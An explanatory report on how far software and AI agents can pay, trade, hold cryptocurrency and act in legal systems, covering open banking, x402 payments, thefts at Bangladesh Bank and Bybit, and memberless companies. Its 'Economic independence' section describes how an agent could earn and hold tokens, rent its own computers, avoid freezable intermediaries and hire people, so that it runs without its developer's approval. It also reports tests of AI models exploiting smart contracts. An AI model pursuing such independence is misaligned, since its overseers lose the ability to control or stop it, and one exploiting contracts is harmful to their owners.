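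In the euro area, cards accounted for 57% of noncash payments by number in the second half of 2025, but only 1.5% by value (€1.8 trillion of €117.8 trillion), according to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026). Credit transfers accounted for 92% of the value in the first half of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider.

#### Cash

A program can't hand over banknotes, so it can pay in cash only by hiring someone to do it. Cash made up 14% of US consumers' payments by number in 2025, according to *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026). Five out of six cash payments were for less than $25.

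Cash withdrawals can be used to roughly estimate cash's share of US consumer payments by value. People withdrew about $0.7 trillion from US cash machines in 2024, compared with $11.5 trillion in card payments. Cards made up just over a third of the value of consumer payments that year, according to Federal Reserve researchers quoted by Payments Dive. If people spent each withdrawn dollar once, cash would make up about 2% of that value. The true share is probably a little higher, because people also get cash from shops and from each other.

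Europeans use much more cash. In 2026, cards overtook cash in euro-area shops for the first time, with 45% of payments against 44% (EconoTimes, *Cards overtake cash in euro area shops for first time, ECB says*, 2026). Including online purchases, cash made up 35% of everyday purchases by number (IT Finanzmagazin, *Zahlungsverhalten*, 2026). In 2024, cash accounted for 52% of shop payments by number and 39% by value (Crowdfund Insider, *Digital Payments Continue to Rise in Euro Area*). In Germany, its share of the value of consumer payments has fallen to 23% (osna.fm, *Germany's Payments Shift*).

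Some of this cash use reflects missing equipment or broken connections. In every euro-area country, at least 12% of consumers had a shop refuse their card or phone in the month before the ECB's survey. O'Brien and Phelps found that in the United States, people who preferred another payment method made about 70% of in-person cash payments.

An electronic payment isn't necessarily one that a program could have made by itself. Only 19% of euro-area card payments were remote in the second half of 2025, according to the ECB, and 37% of US consumers' payments were. For the rest, the buyer usually tapped a card at a till, and had to be there for the haircut or the sandwich however they paid.

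### Permission to read and permission to pay

A bank balance can be fully electronic and still be closed to outside software. Under open banking, a bank lets other companies' software use a customer's account through an API, with the customer's consent. EU law has required banks to give licensed companies access since 2019. Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build common APIs, which opened in 2018. Brazil and Australia also have compulsory schemes.

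Britain's scheme had more than 15 million active users by mid-2025 and handled about 30 million payments a month. Brazil's handled roughly 100 billion API calls in 2024. Calls are a poor measure of use, because a budgeting app may check the same account several times a day without the customer opening the app.

Permission to read lets a program see balances and past transactions, so a bookkeeping program can check whether a customer has paid an invoice. Permission to pay is separate. It normally covers one payment, and the account holder has to confirm the recipient and the amount with their own bank, perhaps with a fingerprint. An AI agent with both permissions could find the water works' unpaid bill and fill in the payment, but a person would still have to approve it.

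British banks also offer a standing permission called a variable recurring payment. The customer sets limits, such as £200 per payment and £500 a month, and a program can then pay within them without asking again. The competition authority's order covers only transfers between a customer's own accounts, so a program can pay a supplier this way only if the bank has chosen to allow it.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a data-sharing rule in October 2024, but it isn't in force. The rule would make banks with at least $850 million in assets share 24 months of transactions with apps the customer has authorised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. It would mainly give those apps a right to read data. A court suspended the rule's deadlines in October 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. The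 first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed while the court's order barred enforcement, as Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) explains.

In August 2026 the CFPB sent a replacement open banking proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). The CFPB had not yet published the text. One of the biggest changes under consideration would let banks charge for data access, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or financial-technology firms to sue, depending on the fee terms.

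American apps can read many bank accounts anyway, because banks and data companies have made private agreements covering more than 100 million accounts. In September 2025, for example, JPMorgan Chase agreed on fees with Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. The dispute over the rule is therefore largely about who pays for access and who can refuse it.

### Trading by algorithm

Stock exchanges are among the most automated markets. A fund buying a million shares usually gives the order to a program, which splits it into small pieces to avoid pushing up the price. The broker's software checks each piece against the broker's limits, and the exchange's computer matches it with a sell order, often in less than a thousandth of a second. In the United States, a clearing house then nets each firm's purchases against its sales, and the trades settle on the next business day, when the shares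 and money change hands.

Estimates of the algorithmic share of US stock trading usually fall between 60% and 75%, but they come mostly from market-research firms and use different definitions. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, showed how much the definition matters in a study of 100 European stocks in 2013, which covered only high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading. Its share of the value traded was 24% when ESMA counted firms that mainly trade this way, and 43% when ESMA identified it by how quickly firms changed or cancelled their orders.

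An algorithmic trade can begin with a human decision. A fund manager may spend weeks deciding to buy a million shares before a program works out when to send each part of the order. Other programs also choose what to trade, and the usual estimates of algorithmic trading don't separate the two kinds.

Bond trading is less automated, partly because many bonds rarely trade. Roughly half of US trading in safer corporate bonds is electronic, and dealers arrange much of the rest by phone or chat.

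### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In the summer of 2012 it installed new trading code on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused an old switch, and on the missed server that switch still turned on a program Knight had stopped using years earlier. The old program should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the code that tracked how much of the order had been filled.

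When the market opened on August 1, the old program kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.2 billion of shares in other companies. It lost about $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these trades piled up, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on the old program there too. The trading stopped only when they shut the system down.

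Knight had to honor most of the trades because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled only those in six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight sold much of the unwanted portfolio to Goldman Sachs the same day, which limited the loss, and needed $400 million from a group of investors to survive. A working limit on its total position could have stopped the trading within seconds. US rules already required brokers to have such controls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for failing to comply.

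### Loans, insurance and large deals

Software can make small, standard loans almost entirely by itself. Upstart, a US lending platform, says about nine in ten of the loans it arranges need no human involvement. For a mortgage, software can recommend approval within minutes, but staff usually check the borrower's documents, and an appraiser may have to visit the house.

An insurer's website can price a car policy immediately. Some insurers' software pays simple claims automatically, but someone usually has to inspect a flooded factory. For unusual risks such as satellites, brokers at Lloyd's of London still negotiate with underwriters, often in person.

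Large corporate deals remain slow even though many of their steps are electronic. A company buying another can read the seller's documents online and wire the price in minutes, but negotiations, shareholder votes and regulators' approval can take months. Even selling part of an existing corporate loan takes much longer than selling stock. The US industry standard is seven business days, and many trades take longer, because the bank that administers the loan has to record the new lender and the borrower often has to agree.

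Better interfaces would speed up record-keeping. They would help less with negotiations, because the terms differ from deal to deal and somebody has to take responsibility for accepting them.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Banks send each other instructions for large international payments over a messaging network called SWIFT. The money moves when the receiving bank changes the balances, which it usually does automatically if the message comes from the right system in the right form.

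In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, used its SWIFT connection to send 35 false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept dollars. The orders totaled about $951 million. The New York Fed first rejected them because they lacked some routing details. The thieves corrected and resent them, and five went through, for a total of $101 million.

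A coincidence led staff in New York to hold back the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million. The orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions, so staff looked more closely. The software screened for sanctioned companies, so a branch on another street might not have raised an alarm.

One of the five payments sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. The thieves had misspelled "Foundation" as "Fandation", so Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and the money was returned.

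The other $81 million reached accounts at a bank in Manila. The thieves had sent the orders on a Thursday night, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, and their malware had disabled the printer that normally recorded each transfer on paper. By the time Bangladesh Bank asked the Manila bank to stop the money, it was a public holiday in the Philippines, and the branch holding the accounts allowed the money to be withdrawn the next day.

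The thieves also needed people in the Philippines. Months earlier, accomplices had opened the Manila accounts under false names, and others later moved the money through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law didn't yet cover. Investigators recovered about $15 million from a casino operator, but most of the rest disappeared once it was converted into cash and gambling chips.

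## Cryptocurrency and smart contracts

The New York Fed could hold back most of the orders in the Bangladesh Bank theft because it kept the account. A blockchain is a record of balances that many computers keep jointly, so no single institution is in that position. The computers accept any payment that follows the rules and carries a valid signature, without checking who signed it or whether the signer is a person.

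### How a program gets and spends money

On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, a program can open and use an account like this:

1. It picks a random 256-bit number, the private key, and calculates a public key and an address from it. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the address to the key.
2. Someone sends tokens to the address.
3. The program writes a transaction that gives the recipient, the amount, a serial number and the highest fee it will pay. It signs this with the private key.
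4. It sends the transaction to a computer on the network, which passes it on to others.
5. A validator checks the signature and the balance and includes the transaction in a block. Validators are computers whose owners have put up a deposit, which they can lose for cheating. The other validators check the block and vote on it.

A new block normally comes every 12 seconds, and a payment becomes final about 13 minutes later.

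A program can create a cryptocurrency address offline, without anyone's permission. To open a bank account, it would need a person or company to be the owner, because the bank would ask who owns the account. Funding the address is harder for the program to do alone, because a new address is empty. The first tokens usually come from a developer who bought them on an exchange.

Anyone who knows the private key to a program's cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and that often includes the person who set up the program. In 2024 Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet.

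### Contracts that trade and lend

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It has its own address and can hold tokens, which move only as its code allows. When someone sends it a transaction, the validators run the code.

Suppose a trading contract holds 500 ether (Ethereum's own currency) and 1,000,000 USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, here at 500 million. If a program takes out 10 ether, the contract must then hold 500,000,000 / 490 = 1,020,408 USDC, so the program pays 20,408 USDC plus a small fee. Before the fee, that is about $2,041 per ether, slightly above the starting price of $2,000. A bigger purchase would raise the price further.

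A lending contract can't check a credit history or sue anyone, so it normally requires collateral. A program might deposit ether worth $15,000 and borrow 10,000 USDC. If the ether's value falls below a set level, say $12,000, the contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take some of the ether at a discount.

All the steps in a transaction succeed or fail together. The validators treat each change as provisional until the last step succeeds. If one step fails, perhaps because the price has moved past the program's limit, they discard all the changes and keep only the fee. This makes "flash loans" possible, in which a contract lends millions without collateral on condition that the borrower repays within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the validators discard the loan along with the other changes.

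The guarantee prevents half-finished jobs, but it doesn't make any step more likely to work, and it covers only what is on the blockchain. A waterworks paying for hypochlorite can't include the delivery in the transaction, so the payment stands even if the truck never comes.

### How much money moves this way

Stablecoins in circulation were worth $283.6 billion on November 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). The total fell by $14.8 billion in November, its sharpest monthly drop since May 2022, and is heading for its first annual decline in three years, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026).

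Stablecoin transfers total far more than the supply because the same tokens move many times. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* cites reported totals of up to $35 trillion a year, most of it trading, internal transfers and automated activity. Visa's public dashboard tries to filter out bots and internal transfers by counting only the largest transfer in each transaction and excluding addresses that sent more than 1,000 transactions or $10 million in 30 days. Rolfe's *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* reports that these filters cut the total for one 30-day period from $4.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The filters are crude, since they could also exclude a busy payroll wallet or an AI agent that makes many tiny purchases.

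Visa (2026) puts adjusted stablecoin volume for 2025 at more than $10 trillion. MEXC's *Visa is settling stablecoin transactions at a $4.5 billion annualized rate* reports that Visa itself processed $14.2 trillion in payments that year, so stablecoin volume was about 70% of Visa's. Mastercard's volume was roughly $9.8 trillion in 2024. But these comparisons overstate how much stablecoins are used for payments, because the adjusted figure still includes a lot of trading, while card payments are mostly for purchases.

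For 2025, the consulting firm BCG counted about $1.5 trillion of investment and trading, $1.1 trillion of exchange activity, and $350–550 billion of payments in the real economy. The total, about $3 trillion, is less than a third of Visa's adjusted figure, so the result depends heavily on who adjusts the data. A blockchain doesn't record what a payment is for, so analysts have to infer it from patterns.

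McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimate that actual stablecoin payments totaled $390 billion in 2025, or 0.02% of the world's payments (McKinsey, *Stablecoins find their niche*). Payments between businesses accounted for $226 billion, and payroll and remittances for about $90 billion, according to Digital Today. Together these are about 3% of Visa's adjusted volume, and some of the remittances were family support rather than wages. Payments are growing even as stablecoin supply shrinks. The data firm Allium counted $482 billion through September 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, according to Whale Alert's *Stablecoin payments rise 45% to $482 billion* (2026). Allium may classify payments differently, so its total isn't directly comparable with McKinsey's.

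### Payments by AI agents

The best-known way for agents to pay with stablecoins is x402, a protocol that Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. When an agent asks a server for data, the server replies with the code and a price. The agent then signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in USDC, without anyone having to approve the individual payment. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the fee, and the server releases the data.

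Cards are badly suited to very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard US online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a five-cent request would be about six times the price.

AI agents can use x402 payments to buy fresh data, computing power or help from a stronger AI model. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase set up. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. Other counts come from *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) and a Visa-funded study with Artemis.

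| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, without identified wash and test traffic | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | 5.5 cents |

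Visa describes its average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to 14 cents per payment. A few larger payments pull the averages up. Payments above $1 made up 95% of agentic payment value on Base, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026).

Most of this traffic isn't real commerce. Ling and colleagues traced the money into and out of each wallet and found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves. Another 64% of the payments stayed within groups of linked wallets and might be fake activity or a company's internal accounting. Only 15% reached someone outside a known group.

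Ling and colleagues could confirm only $187,861 in payments to independent, publicly listed services, though up to $20.3 million might be genuine. An operator can inflate the number of payments almost for free because facilitators pay the blockchain fees, which totaled about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

This casts doubt on more optimistic readings of the same traffic. Jin and colleagues found five sellers for every buyer and took this as a sign of an active market, but they didn't test whether the buyers and sellers belonged to the same operator. Grigera Naón reports that the median new wallet now makes its first payment within 18 minutes of receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. That could mean developers are using agents for regular work, or that an operator is moving money among its own wallets.

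Payments from AI agents are even harder to count, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge, who works at the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, first removed suspicious traffic, which left $25.6 million in payments. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. He tested for varied prices, so he may have missed agents that keep buying the same service.

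Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger total for August 2026 because it counts every payment of the same technical form on five blockchains. Almost all of that money went through a single bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains), and very little came from agents.

The main rival for tiny payments is the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe launched with Tempo in March 2026. The data company Dune explains that an agent approves a spending limit once and then makes many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. According to Visa, the protocol settled about $25,000 over some 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks. OpenAI's and Google's checkout protocols are mostly for larger purchases that a person has asked for.

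### Where others keep control

The company behind a stablecoin can usually freeze it. The token is a smart contract with a list of blocked addresses, and the issuer holds a key that can add to the list. Transfers from a blocked address fail, even if the owner signs them correctly. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, said in early 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion over links to crime. Circle can also freeze its stablecoin, USDC, which made up 99.6% of the value of the x402 payments that Hodge measured.

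Exchanges control most of the practical ways to convert between tokens and bank money, and they check their customers' identities. *Mapping Stablecoin Supply* (Ahmed and Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that exchanges hold $76 billion of reserve-backed stablecoins, nearly 30% of the total. Exchanges can also freeze those balances. An agent can receive tokens without an exchange, but to pay a supplier's bank account it normally has to use one, either directly or through a person or company with an account there.

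Contracts also depend on outside data. A lending contract can't look up the price of ether, so it relies on an oracle, a service that writes such facts to the blockchain. In November 2020 the price of the stablecoin dai jumped by about 30% on Coinbase. The lending contract Compound used that price, so people who had borrowed dai appeared to owe much more, and others seized about $89 million of their collateral. The code worked as designed, but the price didn't reflect the wider market. The problem is worse for physical goods. A contract could hold the water works' payment until the hypochlorite arrives, but someone would have to report the delivery honestly.

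Few suppliers of physical goods accept tokens directly. Shops on Shopify have been able to take USDC since 2025, but by default they receive ordinary money. Crypto-linked cards similarly convert tokens at the till, so the shop gets a normal card payment, as Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* explains. Customers spent $3.7 billion in a year on 1.9 million stablecoin-linked Visa cards, according to Rojan's *Visa reports $3.7bn in stablecoin card volume*. Token holders can use these cards at millions of shops, but a company has to issue the card and can cancel it.

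### American and European rules

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Stablecoin issuers will need a licence and at least a dollar of safe reserves, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. They may not pay interest to holders. Issuers could already freeze or destroy tokens, but the act will require them to be able to do so when they receive a lawful order. From July 2028, US exchanges and similar firms can't offer stablecoins from issuers not authorized under the act. The act exempts transfers between two individuals who use no intermediary.

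In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. Issuers need authorisation and must redeem tokens at face value on request. Tether didn't obtain authorisation, and large exchanges had stopped offering its dollar token to European customers by spring 2025. A transition period for exchanges and other crypto firms ended in July 2026, so they now need a licence too.

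A separate EU law requires exchanges to send the payer's and recipient's names with each transfer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet they hold privately, the exchange must check that the customer controls it.

Neither set of rules stops a program from generating a key. They apply to the companies that issue tokens or exchange them.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a crypto exchange based in Dubai. Most of it was ether in a wallet that required several employees to sign each transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page where employees reviewed transfers, so they thought they were approving a routine transfer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

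The signatures were valid, so the network accepted the transfer. Bybit could watch the ether move but couldn't reverse the transfer. Two months later its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.6% of the money was still traceable, 27.6% could no longer be traced and only 3.8% (about $54 million) was frozen. The organisation behind one of the other stolen tokens recovered about $43 million because withdrawals had a waiting period. Bybit survived by borrowing and buying replacement ether.

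Bangladesh Bank recovered a larger share of the money that reached Manila. Bank staff in that case had held a payment while they asked a question, which nobody could do with the ether.

Even so, a blockchain's validators can intervene if enough of them agree. In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on a smaller blockchain called Sui. Sui's validators refused transactions from the thieves' addresses, which froze about $160 million, and later voted to return it. Ethereum's users reversed a large theft in 2016 by changing the software, but they didn't reverse the Bybit theft.

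### Tests of AI systems against contracts

Smart contracts are unusually exposed to AI systems because their code is generally public, they hold money, and anyone can send them a transaction. In December 2025 Anthropic published a test using simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten AI models produced working attacks on 207 of them, stealing about $550 million in simulated funds. Some of the original thefts may have appeared in the models' training data. For contracts robbed after the latest models' training data ended, the simulated total was $4.6 million.

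Anthropic also tested two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all, and running one of the models cost almost as much.

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a similar test in February 2026, based on 120 serious flaws from past security reviews. In the attack part of the test, the best model exploited about 72% of the flaws, compared with 32% for a model released six months earlier. Models have improved a great deal since then, so both tests probably understate what current models can do. Auditors can use the same abilities to find flaws before a contract holds any money.

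### Economic independence

Jin and colleagues describe agents with crypto wallets as "independent economic actors", and Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, has called cryptocurrency their "native currency", according to crypto.news. The argument is that no bank can deny such an agent a wallet or close the one it has. If the agent can also earn tokens by selling a service and use them to rent the computers it runs on, it could keep running without its developer's money or approval. Zhao and other crypto executives stand to gain if this happens, but it is true that a program can hold and spend money that no bank controls.

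The usual objection is that companies control the useful ways to spend cryptocurrency. TFTC, a pro-Bitcoin site, points out that every USDC payment on Base depends on trusting two companies. Circle can freeze the tokens, and Coinbase runs the computer that sets the order of transactions. An agent could avoid both by holding ether on Ethereum, but ether's price swings a lot and few x402 sellers want it. Large cloud providers generally require an account with a card or bank details, and chemical suppliers want to know who their customers are.

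The reply is strongest for an agent that stays within the law. The Bybit thieves moved most of the stolen money despite these controls, and an agent doesn't need an exchange if someone will accept tokens as payment. RentAHuman, for example, lets people take payment in cryptocurrency, so an agent could hire a person there to buy something in an ordinary shop. So far, such spending appears to be tiny. The agents that Hodge could identify on x402 spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in total, about what one or two full-time American workers earn.

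## Government services, company formation and legal acts

A program can create a crypto wallet by itself, but exchanges and cloud providers usually want to know which person or company is behind the program. A company exists in law only after a government has registered it. Governments also record births, marriages, land sales and court judgments, and software can do some parts of this work much more easily than others.

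### Online forms and automatic decisions

Most official acts go through the same five steps:

| Step | What software can do | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | Check a digital ID, or compare a face with a passport photo | The applicant holds the card or looks into the camera |
| Submit | Fill in the form, attach documents and pay the fee | Some offices want an original document or a handwritten signature |
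| Review | Look for missing answers and compare them with other records | An official visits the site or judges doubtful evidence |
| Decide | Apply a fixed rule, such as an income limit | An official weighs interests where the law leaves a choice |
| Record | Update the register and issue a certificate | Very little, if the register is electronic |

An online form covers only the second step, submitting the application. A restaurant owner might apply for an alcohol licence in ten minutes and then wait weeks while officials hear from the neighbours.

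Software makes some government decisions without an official. When parents register a birth in Estonia, the benefits system determines what they are entitled to and sends them an offer, which they only have to accept. German law allows fully automated decisions only where an official would have no discretion.

Automated decisions can also go badly wrong. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, although their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people before it gave up the method.

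### What the indices count

The United Nations ranks digital government in 194 countries. South Korea came first in the 2026 survey, and Estonia was in the top ten, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). South Korea had ranked fourth in 2024 (Lim, *South Korea tops UN's global e-government ranking*, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675 in 2026.

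The score in the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024* averages three things: online services, telecoms infrastructure and human capital, which includes schooling. A country can therefore improve its score by keeping children in school longer, without putting more forms online, so a score of two-thirds doesn't mean software can reach two-thirds of government. The 2024 survey also added a measure of how well people can use the services.

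The EU's figures come closer to measuring what software can reach. Under its Digital Decade programme, the EU wants all key public services online by 2030, and it tracks the "share of administrative steps that can be done fully online". Van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues explain in *eGovernment Benchmark 2026* (2026) that testers visited more than 14,000 government websites in November 2025 and checked 96 services.

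| Services for | People in their own country | People from other EU countries | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 94.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 |
| Businesses | 98.8 | 78.4 | 88.6 |

Each headline score is the simple average of the other two, so a user from another EU country counts as much as a local, although locals surely make up most of the users. The headline figures understate the scores for ordinary use at home.

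In another way the scores are too high, because the benchmark counts services that only provide information, such as "Check requirements for starting a business", and gives credit when people can find a service through a government portal. It also doesn't measure whether an official makes the decision. Appealing against a tax decision can score well if the form is online, even though somebody has to read the appeal. The testers were people looking at web pages, so the scores don't show whether a program could do the same thing through an API.

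The scores for individual services are more informative than the averages. Registering with the local registry to marry scores only 72.6 for people in their own country, and getting an environmental permit scores 46.6 for businesses from another EU country.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ranked Estonia sixth of 42 countries in its own index for 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026). The index rates policies and initiatives, so it is a less direct measure of what a program could do. No international index measures the share of decisions that software makes by itself.

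### Estonia and the United States

Almost every adult in Estonia has a digital ID, usually a chip card or a phone app. They use one PIN to log in and another to sign documents. Government databases can query each other over a shared network called X-Road, so tax returns arrive mostly filled in. More than half the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online with these IDs.

Since December 2024, couples have also been able to apply for divorce online. Both have to agree and sign. The software handles the paperwork, but a registrar still has to complete the divorce, after at least 30 days. If the couple disagree about the children or the divorce itself, the case may go to court.

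Couples in Estonia can apply online to marry, but both have to attend the wedding. People normally have to give their fingerprints in person to get an ID card. The card then proves who they are, which makes many later visits unnecessary. The OECD found gaps in how consistently Estonia's services work across channels, such as websites and counters, and in how the country measures what users need.

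The United States has just rejoined the UN's top class for digital government, but its government still uses a lot of paper. For decades, federal employees' retirement papers went to a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania, where staff processed them by hand. The government introduced an online retirement application across its agencies only in 2025, and the mine still holds huge numbers of old files.

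The White House budget office said in 2023 that less than 2% of federal forms were digitised, but Americans file more than 90% of individual tax returns electronically. The two figures are compatible because a few forms account for a large share of submissions.

### Setting up a company

Registering a company suits software well because registers mostly check whether the filing is complete and don't judge whether the business is a good idea. Registers differ mainly in how much information they require about the people behind the company.

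| | Wyoming LLC | UK private limited company | Estonian private limited company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online fee | $100 plus a card fee | £100 | €265 |
| Usual time | Minutes | About a day | Often about a day, sometimes up to five working days |
| Identity check | None for the owners | Directors and main owners | The founders' digital IDs |
| Filing by a program | Through private filing firms | Through the register's software interface | Through an API, but founders have to sign |
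| Human director required | No | At least one | Yes |

An LLC (limited liability company) is a flexible American type of company whose owners are called members. A founder can set one up in Wyoming without visiting the state, by entering the company's name and addresses on a website and paying a fee. The company also needs a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in Wyoming that accepts legal papers on its behalf, and many firms sell this service online.

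The harder checks come after a company is formed. It usually needs a federal tax number before it can open a bank account, and the application must name a human "responsible party". The bank then makes its own checks. US law would have required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Britain used to accept directors' names largely on trust. Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before registering a company. Existing directors had to do it over the following year, when their company's annual statement fell due. A director can use a government app that scans a passport and compares the photo with their face, go to a Post Office, or ask an approved firm, such as an accounting practice, to do the check. They then get a personal code to put on filings.

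A formation firm's program can still send the whole application to the register, but a real person must have gone through the check first. They do this only once, and their code then works for every company they direct. The rule therefore makes it much harder to invent directors, but does little to stop one willing person from setting up hundreds of companies through a program.

In Estonia, the founders' digital IDs serve the same purpose. Foreigners can apply for one through the e-Residency scheme, but they have to collect the card in person at a pick-up point, often an embassy, and have their fingerprints taken. After that, they can run an Estonian company from abroad.

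In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a single company form for the whole EU, called EU Inc. Founders could register online within 48 hours for less than €100, with no minimum capital. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before anyone can use the new form, and EU leaders asked for a deal by the end of 2026. The low scores for cross-border services suggest that founders would still face difficulties after registering, since they would have to deal with each country's tax and social security offices.

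### Signatures, notaries, land and courts

A digital signature ties a document to a private key, much as it does a transaction on a blockchain. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the document, and the signer's card or phone encrypts the fingerprint with that key. If anyone changes a word afterwards, the document's fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

EU law gives a "qualified" electronic signature, the strictest kind, the same effect as a handwritten one. The signer must have sole control of it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give their key and PIN to an AI agent. Organisations can instead use an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from them. Their software can apply the seal to thousands of invoices automatically.

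American law is more permissive. A contract is not invalid just because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. This settles many ordinary purchases, but not who is bound when an agent does something its owner didn't want. The rule doesn't cover wills or divorce papers.

Some documents need a notary, an official who checks who is signing. More than 40 US states let notaries do this by video. The signer shows an ID to the camera, software checks it and often asks questions based on the signer's credit history, and the notary watches them sign. The signer doesn't have to travel, but both the signer and the notary still have to be on the call. Estonian notaries can also handle property sales by video.

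Whether software alone can update a land register depends on the type of change. In England and Wales, when a borrower pays off a mortgage, the lender's computer can send a notice to the Land Registry's computer, which deletes the mortgage entry automatically if nothing on the title prevents it. Splitting a plot into several new titles requires a person to examine maps and deeds, and can take more than a year.

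In England, a creditor can file a money claim online, and companies with many claims can send them in bulk from their own systems. If the other side doesn't reply in time, the creditor can ask for judgment and normally gets it without a judge considering the evidence, but a disputed claim goes to mediation or a judge. Estonia's justice ministry has denied 2019 news reports that the country was building a "robot judge" for small claims.

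A default judgment is only a record, so if the debtor doesn't pay, the creditor may need a bailiff, who has to visit in person.

### Could a company run without people?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company with no human members. In outline:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. They adopt an operating agreement, the company's private rulebook, which says that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
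3. They put money into the company.
4. They resign, leaving it with no members.

The LLC in this scheme is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The program effectively makes the LLC's decisions without becoming a legal person itself.

The last step is the weak point, because under the model law that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern replies that the founder could exclude this rule in the operating agreement, since the model law doesn't list it among the rules that an agreement can't change. The founder could also set up two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member.

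Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of autonomous systems, disputes this reading. He argues that courts would read the statutes as a whole and wouldn't let founders use a gap in them to create something legislators never intended. Scherer seems more likely to be right about how a judge would rule if the company had hurt someone. But a company that paid its bills and drew little attention might never come before a judge, and no court appears to have ruled on the arrangement.

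Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thinks such companies are possible and finds this worrying. Unlike a person, a program that commits fraud doesn't risk prison or anything comparable. It could also move the business to a new company in another state if the first state objected.

Since 2021, Wyoming law has let organisations run partly by smart contracts register as LLCs, and the contracts can manage them. Britain and Estonia are much less promising for Bayern's plan because both require a human director.

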